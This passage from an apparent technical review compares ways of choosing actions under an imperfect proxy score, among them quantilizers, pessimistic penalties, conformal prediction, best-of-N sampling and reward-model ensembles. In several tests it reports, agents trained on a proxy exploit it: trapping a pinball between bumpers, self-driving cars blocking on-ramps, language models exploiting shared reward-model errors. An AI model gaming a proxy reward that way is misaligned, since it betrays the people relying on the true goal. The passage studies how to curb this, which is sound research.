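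The best rule is not always a quantilizer, because φ may be more uncertain for some actions than for others. Suppose σ is 0.1 for most actions but 0.5 for the 5% with the highest scores. The best ordinary quantilizer then draws from the top 47% and guarantees 0.49. Skipping the top 5% and drawing from the next 22% guarantees 0.63. In Gillen's own numerical examples, the best rule is often a quantilizer that cuts off the upper end where φ is too uncertain. A commenter on the proposal argued that the best rule should always keep some part of γ and scale it up evenly. If a kept action had not reached the limit of 1/*q*, the agent could move probability to it from a worse action without changing *q*.

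The bound B requires much weaker assumptions than an error model does. φ needn't have the right shape, and the truth needn't be among the hypotheses to which φ gives high probability, because a poor φ gets a high B. B also covers disasters that didn't occur in the test, as long as the designer makes enough allowance for them. That allowance can be so large that the bound is useless. Suppose the loss, after adding C, always lies between 0 and 20. With 1,000 test actions, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) adds 0.77 to the measured average for 95% confidence. A 1% quantilizer multiplies this by 100, giving 77, which is far above the maximum loss of 20. Bounds from theory can be even looser. Gillen cites one that limits the error rate of a classifier of handwritten digits to about 16%, when the estimated true rate is 1.8%.

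The bound doesn't cover situations that differ from those in the test. It also depends on the ratings, so if all the raters overlook the same flaw in the test actions, φ can miss it too and still pass. The bound also has to apply to whole plans. Gillen suggests that an agent could sample a plan one step at a time, making each step depend on the earlier ones, so that the whole plan stays within the limit. The commenter doubted that many real problems can be split up this way without approximation.

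### Separate limits and shared limits

Gillen's agent considers the worst case and draws at random. Other agents consider the worst case and choose deterministically.

One of these agents has a set of priors, or of whole error models, and can't tell which is right. It computes each action's posterior mean under every model and picks the action whose lowest posterior mean is highest. In the earlier example with three error models, the lowest posterior mean was 0.1 for the action that scored 8 and 2.3 for the action that scored 3.3, so the agent picks the second. It would do so even if it had good reason to think the first model 99% likely, and would then give up nearly 4 on average. Like any robustness check, the method also misses a flaw that every model in the set leaves out.

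Another deterministic method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and picks the action with the highest U(*a*) − λσ(*a*), where σ(*a*) measures how unreliable the score is. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this pessimism. Suppose no error is larger than λσ(*a*) in either direction. Let *s* be the chosen action and *b* the best one. Then

V(*s*) ≥ U(*s*) − λσ(*s*) ≥ U(*b*) − λσ(*b*) ≥ V(*b*) − 2λσ(*b*).

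The agent's regret is therefore at most 2λσ(*b*), which depends only on how well it can score the best action, however noisy the bad actions are. With Yudkowsky's ten actions and λ = 2, the top good action scores about 12 − 4 = 8 and the top bad one about 96 − 200 = −104. But λ has to grow with the number of actions. With 1,000 normal errors, λ must be about 3.9 for a 95% chance that they all stay below λσ(*a*).

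This agent has no reason to randomize. The error on each action has its own limit, so every action can be at the bottom of its range at the same time. The averaging argument against randomizing therefore applies to U(*a*) − λσ(*a*) as it does to a posterior mean. Under Taylor's and Gillen's assumptions, by contrast, the actions share one limit. A larger error on one action leaves less room for error on the others, so an agent that randomizes across actions reduces the harm that any single error can do.

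With a set of priors, randomizing may or may not improve the worst-case expected value. Suppose action A is worth 10 under one prior and 0 under another, B is worth 0 and 10, and C is worth 4 under both. C is the best single action because it guarantees 4, but tossing a coin between A and B guarantees an expected value of 5. Randomizing gains nothing in the example with three error models, because the second model is the worst one for the action that scored 3.3, and no other candidate is better under that model. Whenever an action is still the best choice under a prior that is worst for it, taking it for certain gives the best guarantee.

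### Choosing from a set of likely outcomes

Conformal prediction offers a worst-case rule that needs no prior. It turns a model's forecasts into sets of possible outcomes. The designer picks an error rate α, such as 2%, and uses past cases with known outcomes to work out how large the sets must be to contain the outcome of a new case at least 98% of the time. This works with any forecasting model, but a poor one produces large sets. The new case and the past ones must be exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same source in no particular order.

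*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that wants the highest value it can guarantee with probability 1 − α. Given such a set, the agent should take the action with the best worst-case result over the outcomes in the set. The paper proves that the best policy for this goal always has this form, provided the sets are designed for the decision.

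One of their tests used chest X-rays. Suppose the prediction set for a patient contains only "normal" and "COVID-19". Kiyani and colleagues assign these values to the possible actions:

| | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Worst case | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The rule selects more testing. An agent that trusted a forecast of 70% normal and 30% COVID-19 would instead take no action, because that has an expected value of 7, compared with 5.2 for testing.

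Choosing at random would raise the worst *expected* value here. Doing nothing with probability 2/7 and testing otherwise gives 5.7 on average, whichever condition the patient has. But Kiyani and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, and their guarantee applies to the value the patient actually gets, which is 0 for a patient with COVID-19 who is randomly assigned no action.

In the X-ray test, an agent that maximized expected value using calibrated forecasts had the highest average value, but it took no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. The worst-case rule, with α = 2%, reduced this share to under 10% and lowered the average value by less than 5%. In a second test, on film recommendations, the rule with α = 5% recommended 75% fewer films that the user would rate 1 or 2 out of 5, and lowered the average value by 15%.

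The guarantee is an average over all cases, so the optimizer's curse can still occur. If α is 2% and the agent chooses a certain treatment for 5% of patients, all the failures could be among those patients, and the treatment would then fail 40% of the time. Kiyani and colleagues leave guarantees for each chosen action to future work.

### Tests of limited selection

Carey tested quantilization in 2019 on three simulated tasks where maximizing the proxy leads to bad behavior. In Mountain Car, the agent should drive out of a valley as fast as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true value subtracts a penalty for doing so. Carey collected 901, 3,835 and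 380 human attempts at the three tasks, respectively, and built the quantilizers by training neural networks to imitate the attempts with the highest proxy scores.

In all three tasks, the agents trained to maximize the proxy exploited it, and the quantilizers got better true results. Compared with a network that imitated *all* the attempts, the 1% quantilizer did much better in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Taylor's guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, because it was the only task where the hidden effects could never be positive. Even the proxy score didn't clearly rise there as *q* fell, which suggests that the networks weren't reproducing the distribution they were meant to. The top 1% of 380 games is about four games, which is probably too few for a network to learn pinball from.

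Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the designer knows how well the proxy correlates with the true value under a base policy, and they subtract a penalty for departing from that policy. Theirs is the earlier method with which Liu and colleagues compared their own. In one of the five tasks, self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. Cars trained on the proxy alone block the on-ramps, which speeds up the highway and leaves the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

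| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

A penalty on actions compares what the agent and the base policy would do in the same situation. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, it prevented the disaster but did not improve on the base policy. Slightly smaller doses of insulin look harmless one at a time, but over many doses they take the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A quantilizer that chooses repeatedly has the same weakness. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by also penalizing the agent for reaching situations that the base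 policy rarely reaches. In the pandemic task, this still missed most of the possible gain, since an agent trained on the true reward scored −2.65. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because it has no later situations to reach.

The penalty's strength affects the results, and the table reports the strength that gave the best true reward. Liu and colleagues object that a designer who can't observe the true reward can't choose the strength this way. They chose theirs by its worst-case result instead.

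*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) starts from the average squared error of the scores under γ, written ε², which a reward model's developers can estimate from rated answers. If a rule makes no answer more than N times as likely as γ does, its average squared error is at most Nε², so its average error is at most ε√N. With scores from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, the best of 16 answers could be overrated by up to 0.2 on average. For the best of 400, the limit is 1, the whole range.

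Their own method draws answers at random, using the same kind of rule that is best when the designer knows only a correlation, with a weight that rises in a straight line above a cutoff. The next table compares guarantees when ε = 0.1, γ spreads the scores evenly from 0 to 1, and true values have no lower limit:

| Rule | Average score | Worst average error | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy γ | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
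| 22% quantilizer | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Best of 8 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Straight-line rule | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Best of 100 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

With the right setting, the choice of rule hardly matters in this example. It can matter more when good answers are spread unevenly. Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems best-of-N sampling loses an amount proportional to ε<sup>2/3</sup> even with the best choice of N, while their method's loss is at most proportional to ε. If ε falls by a factor of 1,000, the best-of-N loss falls only by a factor of 100. They also prove a limit for every method, including Bayesian ones. If matching the best policy means making good answers 25 times as likely as under γ, then for any method there is some problem with average squared error ε² in which it falls short of that policy by at least 1.25ε.

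Huang and colleagues had the language model Phi-3-Mini answer mathematics and science questions, and scored the answers with four reward models of different sizes. With the smallest reward model, picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers (best-of-N) to grade-school mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the randomized method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the randomized method by 12.4%. Many of the differences between the two methods were within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues think this is because the answers were simply right or wrong. In that case, their theory predicts that best-of-N does nearly as well as possible if N is well chosen. They reported the randomized method at its best setting, so here too they used more knowledge of the true values than ε alone.

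Khalaf and colleagues use such knowledge explicitly in HedgeTune, an algorithm that takes a sample of answers with both scores and true values and calculates how strongly to favor high-scoring answers. It can set *n* in best-of-*n* sampling, or the weight on the score in soft best-of-*n*. In their first experiment, a small language model wrote 60,000 answers to one prompt. The proxy score equaled the true value except among the highest-scoring answers, where the order was reversed. Even when the reversal covered only the top 5%, well-tuned soft best-of-*n* chose answers with a true value about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-*n* did, from about 50 answers upward. In a second experiment, a larger reward model's scores served as the true values, and small reward models were trained on its preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning again found the peak in true value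 where there was one, and where the small model's scores were always at odds with the true values, the best setting was to ignore those scores.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true value changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded, non-negative true value, but it needs a further condition. The theorem holds, for example, if the average true value at each rank, Q(*r*), rises to one peak and then falls. It fails for Q(*r*) = *r* − *r*<sup>10</sup> + *r*<sup>100</sup>, where the average true value is 0.55 for the best of 3 answers, 0.45 for the best of 30 and 0.92 for the best of 1,000. An algorithm that looks for a single turning point could stop at 3.

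### Tests of corrected scores

The most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty is to train several models and see how much their scores differ, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). The models in this ensemble have different random starting points and sometimes different training data. Another method puts a normal prior on a single reward model's parameters and approximates the posterior. A third trains the model to predict a variance along with each score. The agent can then choose the answer with the highest average score across the ensemble or the posterior, or the highest score after subtracting a penalty for disagreement.

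*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models, both for training language models and for picking the best of several answers. The ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained separately. But the language models still exploited the ensembles, because all the members made similar errors.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves both halves of this finding for training with a KL penalty. If the members' errors are unbiased, training on the members' average approaches the result of training on the true reward as members are added. If the members share an error, it approaches the result of training on the true reward plus that error. Such errors are harmful because a KL penalty weights answers exponentially, by e<sup>βU</sup>. With β =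 2, an answer overrated by 2 gets e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, times the weight it should have relative to a correctly scored one.

A shared error also misleads an agent about its own uncertainty. Suppose 1,000 answers have true values with a standard deviation of 1. Each reward model's error has two independent parts, one shared by all members and one of its own, both with a standard deviation of 1. The agent averages the members' scores, estimates the error from their disagreement, and shrinks the average accordingly:

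| Members | Forecast for the top answer | True value of the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.42 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 4.01 | 2.19 |
| 20 | 4.42 | 2.26 |
| Unlimited | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Adding members to the ensemble improves the choice a little but makes the forecast increasingly inflated. A penalty for disagreement wouldn't help, because the members disagree equally about every answer. A posterior over one model's parameters would also miss a bias shared by the people who labeled the training data. Liu and colleagues compared their worst-case method with an ensemble in the chatbot task. The ensemble's true reward was only slightly higher than the reference policy's, and its worst-case reward was lower than their method's.

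Yu and colleagues measure how unusual an answer is instead of how far several models disagree about it. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. It predicts badly on answers unlike those it has seen, so they subtract its prediction error from the score and take the answer with the highest result. The network needs no true values for its training. The table gives accuracy at the best pool size, followed by accuracy with 512 answers:

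| Tasks | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on grade-school mathematics, the only kind of problem the network had trained on. On the other two sets, the agent did better by ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer, which reflects the reward model's weakness on those sets as much as the penalty's success. In a separate comparison on grade-school mathematics, accuracy with 512 answers rose from 72.5% to 81.0% when the penalty's weight increased from 0.2 to 0.8. A developer would need some checked answers to find the right weight.

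Yu and colleagues argue that Huang's method is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Their own penalty has a similar problem, since an excellent answer may also be unusual. It would also miss a flaw common in typical answers, such as needless length.

None of these experiments compares an agent that maximizes a posterior mean with a quantilizer. Khalaf and colleagues' first experiment suggests how such a comparison might turn out. Suppose an answer's true value equals its rank *r* up to the 95th percentile, then falls in a straight line to 0 for the top-ranked answer. A sample of true values would reveal this pattern, and a Bayesian maximizer could use it to pick the answer in its pool closest to the peak. The first column gives each rule's average true value if the pattern holds. The second column gives it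 if the decline actually starts at the 90th percentile and the agent doesn't know:

| Rule | Decline starts at 95%, as expected | Decline starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian maximizer, 100 answers | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 22% quantilizer | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Best of 6 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Copy γ | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Best of 100 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The settings of 22% and 6 are the best for the first column, so all three tuned rules use the same sample of true values. The Bayesian maximizer gains the most from that sample when it is accurate and loses the most when the pattern shifts by five percentiles.
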